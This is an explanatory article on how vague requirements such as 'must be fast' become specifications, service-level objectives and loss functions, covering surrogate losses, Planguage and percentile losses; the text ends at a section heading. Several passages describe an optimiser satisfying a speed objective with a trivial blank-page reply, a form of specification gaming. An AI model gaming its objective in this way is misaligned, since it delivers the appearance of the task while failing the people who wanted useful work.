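# From informal requirements to loss functions: how "be fast" becomes something a machine can optimise, and what formal specification languages add

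## What has to be translated: requirements, specifications and loss functions

A loss function assigns a number to each thing a system does, higher for worse results. Machine learning, like most automatic optimisation, adjusts a system until the average of those numbers is small. People rarely state what they want in that form. They ask for a fast search engine, a safe car or a helpful assistant, and somebody has to turn the adjective into a quantity that a computer can calculate. Software engineers study how to turn wishes into precise descriptions, a field called requirements engineering, while statisticians and machine-learning researchers study how to turn precise aims into functions that a computer can minimise. Formal specification languages, which have a fixed grammar and a mathematical meaning for every sentence, sit between the two.

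The running example here is a search service whose owner has asked for one thing: it "must be fast".

### The terms

A requirement is a statement, usually in ordinary language, of what people want from a system. "The search service must be fast" is one. A specification is a statement precise enough to determine whether a given behaviour meets it, for example "the service sends its complete reply within 200 milliseconds of receiving a query".

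The two also differ in what they are about. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that takes its definitions from a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, treats a requirement as a description of the world as the customer would like it to be. A specification is something that engineers can implement directly and that supports the requirement. Domain assumptions connect them: statements about the world that hold with or without the machine. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which carries this scheme over to machine learning, gives the condition that ties the three together:

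$$D, S \models R$$

The domain assumptions D and the specification S must together guarantee the requirement R. For the search service, R might be that nobody notices a wait, and S the 200 ms limit. D must then include assumptions such as "the network and the user's phone add at most 100 ms" and "people do not notice delays under 300 ms" (both figures are illustrative). On a slow mobile connection the first assumption fails, so the user waits even though the service meets its specification. Inspecting the code would not reveal the fault, because the false assumption is about phone networks. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, the requirements engineer Daniel Berry concludes that the truth of the formula relating D, S and R is an empirical matter, however formal it looks. He adds that for a learned system, D must include the claim that the training data represent the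 real world.

The other terms are numerical. A metric is a defined procedure for turning behaviour into a number. Here, it measures the milliseconds between the arrival of a query and the departure of the last byte of the reply. A statistic, such as a mean or a percentile, summarises many of these numbers. The objective is the whole quantity that an optimiser improves. It is often the sum of several losses, such as a penalty for slowness plus a penalty for poor results. A constraint is a limit that the system must respect, with no credit for doing better than the limit. If the owner caps spending on servers at $10,000 a month, designs that cost $6,000 and $9,000 a month satisfy the constraint equally.

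Specialists use the word "specification" more loosely than this. *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Dagstuhl seminar where some specialists counted nearly every software artefact, including code, as a specification. The participants gave up on a shared definition and agreed to discuss the properties of specifications instead.

### How an optimiser uses a loss

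Suppose the service has one adjustable setting, θ, the number of documents (in thousands) that it examines for each request. Three recorded requests differ in difficulty, taking 10, 15 and 65 ms per thousand documents. At θ = 10, they take 100, 150 and 650 ms. If the loss of a request is its time, the average loss is 300 ms.

Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, call this average over recorded examples the empirical risk, and describe training as the search for settings that make it small. The usual method is gradient descent, which measures the slope of the average and takes a step downhill:

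$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(t_i(\theta)),\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\lambda\,\frac{d\mathcal{R}}{d\theta}$$

Here L is the loss, t_i(θ) is the time request i takes, and λ sets the size of the step. In the example the average is 30θ, so the slope is 30. With λ = 0.1, the first step takes θ from 10 to 7 and the average from 300 to 210. A neural network has millions or billions of settings instead of the single θ, but the method is the same.

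The owner specified a limit of 200 ms, though, and a low average does not guarantee that every request meets it. The loss that matches this limit exactly is 0 for a request that meets it and 1 for one that misses it, so its average is the share of late replies.

| θ | Times (ms) | Average time | Share late | Average excess over 200 ms |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 10 | 100, 150, 650 | 300 | 1/3 | 150 |
| 7 | 70, 105, 455 | 210 | 1/3 | 85 |
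| 4 | 40, 60, 260 | 120 | 1/3 | 20 |
| 3 | 30, 45, 195 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

As θ falls from 10 to 4, the third request gets much faster but the share of late replies does not change. The slope of that share is zero, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) states the general fact that a loss that only jumps between 0 and 1 has a derivative of zero wherever it has a derivative. The standard remedy is a surrogate loss, which is easy to optimise and stands in for one that is not. The last column of the table is a surrogate that falls steadily as the slow request gets faster and goes flat once all three requests are inside the limit. Duarte and colleagues make the same kind of substitution when they train a network to tell electrons from protons. They use the squared difference between the label and the network's output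 in place of the obvious loss, which counts wrong labels.

Average time, by contrast, keeps falling as θ decreases to 0, where the service examines no documents and immediately returns nothing. This is a trivial solution, one that meets the stated aim but does no useful work.

### What gets lost on the way

The full chain runs from a wish to a measurement, from many measurements to a statistic, from the statistic to an objective with constraints, from the objective to a loss that a computer can minimise, and finally to the optimised system. Each step can lose information that later steps cannot recover.

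Much of the actual need is lost before anyone measures anything, because nobody stated it. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote on software assurance, treats a written requirement as only a proxy for that need, and the step from requirement to specification as a translation between two languages. One of Shaw's examples, originally from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, is a computer that controls a chemical reactor. The requirement read: "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were". The sentence seemed clear to both groups who used it, but the system engineers meant the temperature and pressure in the reactor, while the programmers took "controlled variables" to be values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, so the software left it open, and the reactor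 overheated.

Measurements also leave things out. Shaw visited a chemical plant that had just gathered all its instrument readings in one control room but had less control than expected. Experienced operators used to catch problems on their rounds by noticing a new smell or a change in a sound, which no instrument recorded. In the search service, a server clock doesn't measure the time a phone spends drawing the page.

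The easiest loss to show is the one caused by summarising. Response times of 100, 150 and 650 ms have a mean of 300 ms, and so do three response times of 300 ms, so someone who sees only the mean cannot tell a service that treats all users alike from one that keeps a third of them waiting. Shaw proposes that engineers keep a record of several values, with the source of each and how far to trust it. For latency, the record might hold a requirement (10 ms or less, 90% of the time), a benchmark result (8 ± 2 ms, high confidence) and an engineer's worry about risky interactions. An optimiser cannot minimise such a record, so somebody still has to choose a single number, but the record preserves the information that this choice leaves out.

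The last thing lost is exactness, because a surrogate with a usable slope can rank designs differently from the specification. Suppose the limit is 200 ms, and one service answers three requests in 210 ms each while another answers them in 100, 100 and 500 ms. The surrogate prefers the first service because its average excess over the limit is 10 ms, compared with 100 ms for the second. But the specification counts late replies, and the first service is late three times while the second is late only once. Theorists have worked out when such reversals do no harm in the end. The condition, which *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification* (2026) calls calibration, is roughly that getting close to the best possible surrogate loss also gets close to the best possible original loss. In the example, the two losses agree on the best design if some available design meets the limit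 on every request, because zero average excess means zero late replies. If no design can, the optimiser may choose one with more late replies than necessary. The problem is harder for search results because, as *Beyond Surrogates* (2026) explains, ranking metrics score a whole list with weights that depend on position, while the usual surrogate scores one item at a time.

### One text, many programs

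Even a precise specification usually leaves choices open. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026), course notes on software construction, gives the example of a function that must return a position at which a given value occurs in a list. In the list 7, 3, 7, a program that searches for 7 from the front returns position 0, and one that searches from the back returns position 2. Both are correct. The notes call such a specification underdetermined. They describe any specification as a region in the space of all possible programs, with a stronger specification covering a smaller region.

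This is harmless and even useful with a cooperative programmer, who can pick the quickest or clearest program in the region and change it later without upsetting anyone who relied only on the text. But the region for "reply within 200 ms" also contains a service that returns last week's stored results and one that sends a blank page. A programmer who knows what a search engine is for would not deliver the blank page. An optimiser ranks the programs in the region only by the objective, and if the objective is speed alone, the blank page ranks first. In *Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) examine the same gap from a requirements engineering perspective and repeat the comparison with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched should turn to gold also applied to his food.

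Language models that write programs from a description fall somewhere in between, since they have learned from human text what people usually mean. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models met an unstated requirement with more than 98% accuracy in 41.1% of cases. However, their guesses varied with the wording of the prompt, and after a model update performance fell almost twice as much on unstated requirements as on stated ones.

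When a requirement is ambiguous, a model can write the same wrong program every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested for this by sampling programs repeatedly for the same task and grouping those that gave identical outputs on all test inputs. One task asked for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs always returned the largest number, but the hidden tests required the largest *integer*. Across three models from 2025, such consistent errors affected 3% of tasks in the HumanEval benchmark, 11% in MBPP and 32% in LiveCodeBench. These figures include any consistent error, so some of the 32% may reflect bad programming rather than misreading. The evidence for misreading is clearer in deliberately vague versions of MBPP tasks, where the rate could exceed 50%. Newer models may well do better, but users still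 couldn't tell from the programs' agreement whether the shared reading was right.

### What "declarative" means

A declarative description states what result someone wants and leaves to software how to reach it. Suppose the owner of the search service wants a list of slow requests. In the database language SQL the whole instruction is:

`SELECT id FROM requests WHERE milliseconds > 200;`

The alternative is a hand-written procedure that reads each line of the log, compares its time with 200, and keeps or drops the line. If somebody later adds an index that sorts requests by time, the database can jump straight to the slow ones without any change to the query, but the procedure will keep reading every line until a programmer rewrites it. Kordjamshidi, Roth and Kersting (2019), in *Declarative Learning-Based Programming as An Interface to AI Systems*, summarise the declarative approach as programming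 the *what* and not the *how*. MIT's notes recommend this approach for specifications because a step-by-step description can imply guarantees by accident. For example, "Goes down the list until it finds the value" suggests that callers will get the first occurrence, which the writer may not have intended.

An objective is also declarative in this sense, because it specifies a quantity to minimise and leaves the method to the optimiser. Being declarative does not guarantee safety. The SQL query has exactly one correct answer, whereas many different systems can reach the same low average loss. "Make it fast" is as declarative as an SQL query, but it has no fixed meaning.

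### Can a learned task have a specification?

A limit on response time is easy to write down once somebody has chosen it. Many tasks that engineers give to machine learning are hard to specify, and Kästner (2025) argues in *Machine Learning in Production* that this is why engineers use machine learning for them. The tax code defines what a function that computes tax deductions should return. Transcribing the speech in an audio file can be described in one line, but no rule settles which transcripts are correct.

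In *RE for AI*, the slides for a talk, Berry (2021) recounts asking people who build AI systems how to write a specification for deciding whether an AI does its task correctly. They shrugged. When Berry asked how they know that a finished system is correct, they listed recall, precision and accuracy. Berry replied, "But those are evaluations!" and asked which values would count as correct, but they shrugged again.

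Berry answers that the specification consists of the measures, the acceptable values for them, and enough about the context to justify those values. For example, a program that picks out images with stop signs might be given 1,000 images, 200 of them with a sign, and return 400, of which 190 are right. It has found 95% of the images with signs (its recall), and 47.5% of the images it returned are correct (its precision). This is a good result if people will check the output before using it to train another system, because they have to look through only 400 images instead of 1,000. In a moving car, the same precision would cause constant needless braking and rear-end collisions. When a figure narrowly misses its threshold, somebody has to judge whether the result is acceptable. Berry concedes that such a specification is as vague as the criteria for "fast response time".

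In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) argue that in most fields people know some requirements before they collect any data, and that developers ought to build these into the dataset, the model design, the loss and the tests. Their main example is ROAD-R, a set of driving videos with 243 logical rules about which labels may occur together. For instance, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Six leading video models, trained in the ordinary way, broke at least one rule in at least 89% of their predictions, whatever the confidence threshold. In another example, models predicted a patient's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk cannot fall as the period grows, yet for over 99% of patients the neural networks' predictions fell at least once. This figure is less damning than it sounds, because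 the developers had trained a separate model for each period and nothing kept the ten consistent, but it does show that accuracy for each period does not guarantee consistency across periods.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Giunchiglia and colleagues use rules that every correct output must obey, and accept that nobody knows all the requirements at the outset, while Berry wants a statement that completely separates correct outputs from incorrect ones. "Never red and green at once" is true and worth enforcing, but it doesn't rule out a model that calls every light green. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Ekaterina Komendantskaya said partial rules are most useful when a learned component has no specification of its own but engineers know when the surrounding system becomes unsafe, as they often do for a distance or a drug dose. Even these rules are in short supply. *Assuring Learning-Enabled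 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists the "specification bottleneck" as the first challenge in its field, and proposes that AI models draft candidate requirements for formal checks and human reviewers to test.

The search service needs both kinds of statement. Its owner can use a clock to check whether a reply arrived within 200 ms. Whether the reply contained the right results is a question of Berry's kind, which the owner can answer only with measures, thresholds and some knowledge of who is searching and for what.

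## Turning a vague word into a measurement

Before anyone can measure whether the search service replies within 200 ms, somebody must decide when to start the clock, when to stop it and whose queries to time. The word "fast" specifies none of this. Glinz (2008) explains in *A Risk-Based, Value-Oriented Approach to Quality Requirements* that such vagueness can lead developers to build a system slower than the customer expected, or to spend money on speed that nobody needed. It also leaves the two sides with no criterion for settling a disagreement about whether the finished system is fast. Glinz rewrites "the response time must be fast" as a requirement to respond in under 0.5 seconds for 98% of all user input actions.

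That is far better, but a tester would still need to know whether the half second ends when the first result appears or when the page is complete, and how many other people are using the system at the time.

### What written requirements leave out

Most performance requirements contain a number. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Light over Heavy*, examined 212 of them, mostly from academic projects, and found at least one target figure in 83.5%. The other 16.5% used wording like "shall be fast". Eckhardt, Vogelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Challenging Incompleteness of Performance Requirements by Sentence Patterns*, examined an older sample of 58 requirements from 11 industrial specifications at five companies, and 93% of those they analysed gave an explicit value. That share is slightly too high for the whole sample, because it leaves out eight requirements that were too vague or incomplete to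 analyse, such as "No significant decrease in performance is permitted".

The missing details concern how to measure the number. Of the 35 requirements about timing, only 43% specified the events that start and stop the clock, 43% the load on the system, and 3% when to take the measurements. Eckhardt and colleagues judged 68% of their sample incomplete under a definition of completeness in which all three details are optional.

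### The decisions, in order

Suppose somebody searches from a phone on a slow connection (all figures for the search service are illustrative). The query reaches the server 60 ms after the user presses the button. The first byte of the reply leaves the server at 180 ms and the last at 230 ms, and the results appear on the screen at 420 ms. The query took 120 ms from arrival to first byte, 170 ms from arrival to last byte (the definition used so far), and 420 ms from button to screen. It meets a 200 ms limit under both server definitions but takes more than twice the limit under the user's. A requirement therefore needs to define its start and stop events before it sets a limit. One railway requirement in Eckhardt and colleagues' sample shows how to write this down, with a start event, a stop event, a limit of 1.5 seconds and a note that the figure includes the delay for displaying the information.

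The next decision is where to measure load time. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of the company's workbook on running reliable services, compares three ways to find the share of home page requests that load in under 100 ms. The server's log already exists, but it misses requests that never reach the server. A test program that repeatedly loads the page in its own browser catches those failures but can miss problems that affect only some users. A script inside the page comes closest to measuring what users experience, but the team has to change the page and build a reliable system to collect the script's reports.

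With a 200 ms limit at the search server, the owner had to assume that the network and the phone would add no more than 100 ms, but in the example above they added 250 ms. If the owner instead measures in the browser and sets the limit at 300 ms, each reading includes the actual delay, so the assumption is unnecessary. However, the engineers are then responsible for delays on phone networks they don't run.

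Somebody also has to decide which requests count. Suppose people type 900,000 queries in four weeks and 60,000 of the replies are late. That is 6.7%, which misses a target of 95% on time. If the log also includes 300,000 automated queries, all answered in a few milliseconds from stored results, the late share drops to 5% and the service meets its target, though users would notice no change. Failed requests need a rule as well, since an error message sent in 5 ms should not count as a fast reply. Different kinds of request may also need different limits. Google's workbook suggests one objective for requests that hold up a page and a much looser one for file downloads.

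Load matters because response times usually rise with traffic, and many services slow down abruptly beyond some point, as *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in Google's earlier handbook, warns. It adds that a team cannot set a target for incoming traffic, because users decide how many queries they send. The load belongs with the domain assumptions described in the previous section. For example, the service will answer within 200 ms as long as no more than 500 queries arrive per second.

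The measurement period determines how long the service can be slow and still meet its target. If traffic is even, the search service could be slow for everybody for about 34 hours in a four-week period and still answer 95% of queries on time. A daily check would catch this, but it would also raise an alert for every slow afternoon. Google's workbook recommends a rolling four-week window for general use, with weekly summaries. The window should be a whole number of weeks so that it always contains the same number of weekends.

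The threshold now has a definite meaning, but it still doesn't specify how to value results on either side of it. Wang and Chen compare "the search shall take no longer than 15 seconds" with "the search shall return in 15 seconds". They read the first as a strict limit, perhaps with some preference for faster searches, and the second as a target that allows some tolerance above 15 seconds and gives no credit for going below it. A customer may not have intended either distinction. Wang and Chen had 259 requirements after splitting those that contained two figures, and every one was imprecise about tolerance, the value of doing better, or how much would be enough.

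One way to remove this imprecision is to replace the threshold with a curve that gives each response time a satisfaction score between 0 and 1. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Conjecture and Inquiry*, start by assuming a tolerance of 10%. For the search service that would give:

$$s(t)=\begin{cases}1 & t\le 200\\[2pt] \dfrac{220-t}{20} & 200<t<220\\[2pt] 0 & t\ge 220\end{cases}$$

On a curve that assigns a score to each response time, a reply after 205 ms scores 0.75. Subtracting the score from 1 gives a loss function. People often cannot state their own tolerance until they see a curve they disagree with, so Wang and Chen's software adjusts the curve by asking the person who wants the system multiple-choice questions. After at most five rounds, its curves were closer to the reference curves than those from ten other methods. However, the engineers who answered the questions already had the reference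 curves in mind, so the experiment shows that the questions can extract a preference somebody already holds, but not whether they help a person who hasn't formed one.

The last item is who chose the number, and why. The customer often doesn't choose it. Modeling Languages, a software engineering blog, reports that in a 2012 study the software architect usually defined requirements of this kind, although a related post on the blog says the study rests on only 13 interviews. The reason for a number can also be lost. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build software that sorts patients' messages by urgency. The project had two different minimums for the share of critical cases the software must catch, 0.91 in one document and 0.95 in another, and Bayizere could not trace either to a source. The project kept 0.95 because loosening a safety threshold without evidence seemed worse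 than keeping an unexplained one.

Google's workbook recommends that teams record who wrote, checked and approved each target, and why they chose its value, even if the choice was arbitrary. It also recommends that three groups agree to the target. Product managers must accept that anything slower is bad enough for users that engineers should spend time fixing it. Developers must commit to act when the service misses the target too often, and the people who run the service must believe they can meet it without exhausting themselves.

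### Planguage

To write such decisions down, the consultant Tom Gilb developed Planguage, a specification language made of keywords, each followed by a short entry. *How to Quantify Quality* (Gilb, 2005) distinguishes the keyword *scale*, which defines the quantity and its unit, from *meter*, which is a practical method for finding where a system stands on that scale. One scale can have several meters, just as Google's three methods all estimate the same share of fast page loads. People can also use a scale before any meter exists. Gilb's example, "I want to take a trip to the moon in nine picoseconds", is a perfectly clear requirement without any measurement.

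Karl Wiegers and Joy Beatty give a complete example in Modern Analyst's *Specifying Quality Requirements With Planguage*. In ordinary language, their requirement is that a system should display an accounting report within 8 seconds at least 95% of the time. The table shows their entries, slightly shortened, beside a version for the search service.

| Field | Accounting reports | Search service |
|--|--|--|
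| Ambition: the purpose in plain words | Fast response when generating accounting reports | Nobody notices a wait for search results |
| Scale: the quantity and its unit | Seconds from pressing Enter or clicking OK until the report begins to appear | Milliseconds from a query's arrival at the server until the last byte of the reply leaves |
| Meter: how to measure it | Stopwatch tests on 30 reports that represent a field office accountant's work | Server log of all queries typed by people, over a rolling four weeks; browser timings from a sample of phones as a check |
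| Tolerable: the worst acceptable level | (none) | 95% of queries within 400 ms |
| Goal: the level to reach | 8 seconds or less for 95% of reports (source: field office manager) | 95% of queries within 200 ms (source: the owner) |
| Stretch: a more desirable level | 2 seconds for predefined reports, 5 seconds for all | 95% of queries within 100 ms |
| Wish: the ideal | 1.5 seconds or less for all reports | All queries within 50 ms |
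| Defined conditions | A specified computer with a single user, at least 70% of its processor free and a 30 Mbps connection | No more than 500 queries per second |

The scale in the accounting example measures the time until the report *begins* to appear. Wiegers and Beatty point out that a user who expected the whole report within 8 seconds would say the system had failed, while the developer would insist it had passed. If they write down the stop event, they can have this argument earlier, while the answer is still easy to change.

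The defined conditions describe a nearly idle machine, so the requirement does not cover a computer that is busy with other work. The goal is precise, but the meter, a stopwatch test of 30 reports, takes too few readings to tell whether a system near the limit has met it. If 95% of 30 reports must be on time, only one may be late. A system that meets the goal exactly, with 5% of its reports late at random, has about a 45% chance of producing two or more late reports among 30, so it would fail the test almost half the time. A system with twice the permitted share of late reports would still pass about 18% of the time.

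Having several levels also helps whoever later writes the objective. Wiegers and Beatty treat the goal as the minimum acceptable level, so their example needs no "tolerable" entry. Other users of Planguage separate the two. In an example in the magazine Methods & Tools, a task used to take 65 minutes, with 35 minutes as tolerable and 25 as the goal. The team expected one design change to cut the time to 45 minutes, halfway to the goal, and so scored it at 50%. On the same scale, a design that just reached the tolerable 35 minutes would score 75%. An optimiser would treat the tolerable level as a constraint and give credit for progress towards the goal.

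Planguage is declarative but only partly formal. Its keywords are fixed, but the text after them is ordinary English, so a person has to decide what "represent a field office accountant's work" means before a program can run the test.

### Indicators and objectives

Engineers who run online services use a smaller vocabulary for the same job. In Google's handbook, a service level indicator (SLI) is a carefully defined quantitative measure of some aspect of the service, such as response time. A service level objective (SLO) is a target value or range for that indicator. A service level agreement adds consequences, such as a refund to customers if the service misses its objectives.

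The handbook's example is also a search service, which finds passages in Shakespeare. Its engineers decide to return results "quickly", which becomes an objective that the average request should take less than 100 ms. The chapter calls 100 ms arbitrary and argues only that faster is better, because slow services drive users away. Averages hide slow requests, so the chapter later gives objectives of the form "99% of requests in less than 100 ms".

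The handbook recommends standard definitions so that a team doesn't have to repeat every measurement decision for each new objective. The team might agree once that all its response times are measured at the server up to the last byte, cover every machine in a cluster, and are averaged over one minute. Each objective then needs to state only its exceptions. The team can safely use short statements internally, but an outsider who doesn't have the definitions learns little more from "99% in 100 ms" than from "quickly".

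The workbook recommends expressing an indicator as the number of good events divided by the total. If the owner of the search service wants 95% of queries answered within 200 ms, and a million queries arrive in four weeks, 50,000 may be late. Google calls this allowance the error budget. When a service has used it up, the team might stop adding features and work on reliability until the service recovers.

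The handbook advises starting with what users care about and working backwards to an indicator, because objectives built on whatever is easy to measure turn out less useful. In the Shakespeare service, for example, the server could respond promptly while a badly written script in the page kept users waiting, and only a measurement in the browser would reveal the delay. Yet the workbook tells teams to start with indicators that need minimal engineering work, and to use server logs if the alternative would take months. Gilb's distinction between scale and meter removes most of the conflict, because his warning is against choosing the easy scale. A team that has chosen the wait a user experiences as its scale can begin with an easy meter, as long as it remembers that the server log is a stand-in and checks it against something else.

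Complaints can serve as that check. The workbook plots the number of support tickets each day against the share of the error budget lost that day. The two rise together except on two days. On one, users filed 40 tickets but the indicators showed no loss, which may point to a problem the indicators cannot detect. On the other, users filed only five tickets although 10% of the budget was lost, so the target may be stricter than users need. Neither explanation is certain, because some tickets have nothing to do with reliability.

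A team can also take the easy option when setting a target, by copying the service's present performance. In the workbook's example, a service whose 90th percentile is 432 ms (90% of requests are at least that fast) gets a first target of 450 ms. The service can meet this target without improving, but not if it gets much slower. The handbook advises against this because it can commit a team to a level that takes heroic efforts to maintain, while the workbook accepts it as a starting point for teams that will revise the target.

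The handbook also warns against doing much better than the objective, because users come to depend on the performance they get. Google introduced planned outages for its Chubby service, which had been too reliable. The handbook suggests that engineers might also design a system so that it isn't faster under light loads. A loss function that keeps falling as response times drop below 200 ms would reward speed that these engineers might remove.

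### How far to quantify

Gilb would put a number on every critical quality. *Principles for Quality Requirements*, Chalmers' slightly adapted version of the list in Gilb's book *Competitive Engineering*, words one of Gilb's principles as "Bad numbers beat good words". The argument is that people can see where a poor number goes wrong, so they can improve it systematically.

Glinz objects to the cost of quantifying requirements. To quantify "user friendly" with ISO/IEC 9126, the international standard of the time, a team would have to agree on values for 28 measures and later calculate them all. The standard could still omit an important measure, such as the share of attempts that customers fail to complete or abandon on a website where untrained customers track their orders. Choosing only a few of the measures is cheaper, but developers may concentrate on those and neglect the rest until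 the whole system is worse than it would have been with no numbers. Glinz therefore defines the value of writing a requirement down as the reduction in the risk of building the wrong system, minus the cost of specifying it. Full quantification is still best where the risk is high. Where it is lower, a team can describe a quality in words, point to an existing product as an example, or leave the quality unwritten if everyone already understands it.

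Glinz applies this to an invented group of volunteers who drive elderly and disabled people to appointments and need scheduling software. A deaf user wants immediate confirmation of a booking in most cases. The consequences of missing this requirement are low to medium, but numbers are easy to find, so Glinz specifies confirmation "in less than 30 seconds" in at least 90% of cases. A dispatcher wants the software to be as simple as the present spreadsheet. This requirement matters more, but Glinz leaves it unwritten because simplicity is hard to quantify and the dispatchers, one of whom runs the company building the software, already share an understanding with the developers.

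The two positions differ less than their slogans do. Gilb also tells readers to specify only as much detail as is worth the effort, and the Chalmers list proposes a limit of about ten qualities. They disagree about what to do when in doubt. Gilb advises going into more detail, since past projects have tended to specify too little, while Glinz answers that many successful products never had fully quantified requirements. Neither offers a controlled comparison. Bayizere's medical project provides some support for both sides. Its specification required a million training examples, which a program produced in 130 seconds by varying 165 hand-written phrases. The total was misleading as a guarantee of quality, because it made a tiny collection look large. But the same specification also set a minimum count of *distinct* phrases, and that requirement exposed the problem.

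There is little dispute about quantifying speed, since Glinz lists performance among the qualities that a single metric can capture and sees the only difficulty as getting people to name a threshold. The dispute returns when an optimiser replaces human developers. Glinz's easier alternatives to measurement all depend on a supplier who shares the customer's understanding or can generalise from an example, and gradient descent on response times does neither. An optimiser also ignores whatever its objective and constraints leave out, so Glinz's warning about measuring only a few qualities applies with more force. Human developers could check whether the search results are any good by letting some users try a prototype, as Glinz suggests for qualities that are hard to quantify, but an optimiser that tries thousands of designs needs a substitute for those users' judgement before it starts.

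## Choosing the statistic and the loss that targets it

Once the owner has decided how to time a query, the server log fills with response times, and the requirement has to cover all of them at once. That takes a statistic. Google's handbook shows a chart of a service whose typical request takes about 50 ms, while 5% of requests take 20 times as long. Suppose the search service behaves in exactly this way, with 95% of requests taking 50 ms and 5% taking 1,000 ms. The mean is

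$$0.95\times 50+0.05\times 1000=97.5\ \text{ms}$$

so the service meets a target of "average under 100 ms", although one request in twenty takes a full second.

The table compares this target with four others. More than 90% of requests take 50 ms, so the 90th percentile is 50 ms. The slowest tenth consists of all the slow requests and an equal number of fast ones, so its average is halfway between 50 and 1,000 ms. The last column repeats the calculations for a service whose slow requests take five seconds.

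| Requirement | Slow requests take 1,000 ms | Slow requests take 5,000 ms |
|--|--|--|
| Average under 100 ms | 97.5 ms, met | 297.5 ms, missed |
| 90th percentile within 200 ms | 50 ms, met | 50 ms, met |
| 95% of requests within 200 ms | 95%, just met | 95%, just met |
| 99% of requests within 200 ms | 95%, missed | 95%, missed |
| Slowest tenth within 200 ms on average | 525 ms, missed | 2,525 ms, missed |

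The percentile and the shares are the same in both columns because they depend on how many requests are slow, not on how slow they are. The mean differs, but very different sets of response times can have the same mean, as the first section showed.

The handbook reports that people typically prefer a slightly slower system to one whose response times vary a lot. Some of Google's teams therefore watch only very high percentiles, reasoning that if the 99.9th percentile is good, the typical experience must be good too. This works only if the limit is a time that users would accept for every request. A service that always takes 190 ms easily meets a 200 ms limit at the 99.9th percentile, but its median is almost four times that of the example. When the whole distribution of response times matters, the handbook suggests setting several targets, such as 90% of calls within 1 ms, 99% within 10 ms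 and 99.9% within 100 ms.

The right percentile also depends on where in the system latency is measured. *The Tail at Scale*, an article on large web services, considers a server that usually answers in 10 ms but takes a second for one request in a hundred. If a user's query waits for 100 such servers, 63% of queries take more than a second, because only 0.99^100, or 37%, avoid every slow reply. In a real Google service, the 99th percentile was 10 ms for a single server's reply and 140 ms for all the replies to arrive. If delays are independent, each of 100 servers would have to be fast 99.99% of the time to keep 99% of queries fast. The percentiles of successive steps, unlike their means, can't simply be added to get the figure for the whole.

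### Which loss goes with which statistic

Suppose a model has to predict the response time of the next request with a single number, and a loss function scores the prediction once the request has finished. In the example, the average absolute error is 47.5 ms for a prediction of 50 ms and 90.25 ms for a prediction of 97.5 ms. The average squared error ranks them the other way, at 45,125 ms² for 50 ms and about 42,869 ms² for 97.5 ms. Average absolute error is smallest at the median, here 50 ms, and average squared error is smallest at the mean, here 97.5 ms, so choosing the loss also determines which statistic the model is trained to predict.

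Statisticians call a statistic elicitable if some loss has it as its unique best answer. In symbols, a statistic T is elicitable if there is a loss L such that, for every distribution of the response time t under consideration,

$$T=\arg\min_x\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(t,x)\right]$$

with no other x doing equally well. The mean, the median and the other percentiles are elicitable, with some technical conditions.

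*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows what happens when the loss and the statistic don't match. Three imaginary forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. One, the statistician, knows how the simulation works and forecasts the true mean for each day, while each of the other two gives the same number every time.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error relative to the forecast |
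|--|--|--|--|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist (always 5) | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist (always 0.05) | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

Each forecaster scores best under one of the three losses. The price usually stays low and occasionally jumps, so its median is less than half its mean, and forecasts of the mean score badly on absolute error. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median would have scored 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should either name the statistic or disclose the loss in advance. Naming the statistic is the declarative choice because it leaves open how the forecaster arrives at the number.

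For a percentile, the standard choice is the pinball loss. If x is the prediction, t the actual time and τ the percentile written as a fraction, it is

$$L_\tau(t,x)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(t-x) & t>x\\[2pt](1-\tau)\,(x-t) & t\le x\end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.99, a prediction that is 1 ms too low costs 99 times as much as one that is 1 ms too high. Raising the prediction by 1 ms adds 1 − τ to the loss of every request that already finishes within it and takes τ off the loss of every request that doesn't. These effects balance when a share τ of requests finishes within the prediction, which is the definition of the percentile. The average losses for the example are:

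| Prediction | τ = 0.90 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.99 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 50 ms | 42.75 | 45.125 | 47.025 |
| 1,000 ms | 90.25 | 45.125 | 9.025 |

The best prediction is 50 ms for the 90th percentile and 1,000 ms for the 99th. At τ = 0.95, every value from 50 to 1,000 ms ties for best, because exactly 95% of requests take 50 ms or less and the rest take at least 1,000 ms. The 95th percentile is therefore not unique, so no loss can single out one value.

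Naming the statistic still leaves a choice of loss. A whole family of losses fits the mean, and another family fits each percentile (*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, 2026). For example, the pinball loss still targets the same percentile if it compares the logarithms of the times. The same perfect prediction is best under every loss in a family, but the losses can rank imperfect predictions differently, as Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues stress in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015). Suppose two requests take 10 and 1,000 ms. One model predicts 20 and 1,000 ms, and the other predicts 10 and 1,100 ms. The first has the smaller error in milliseconds and the second has the smaller error in ratios, so somebody has to decide which kind of error matters. Ehm and colleagues avoid this decision in some cases by plotting the two models' losses for every possible threshold. A model that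 does better at all of them also does better under every loss in the family.

### Tail averages

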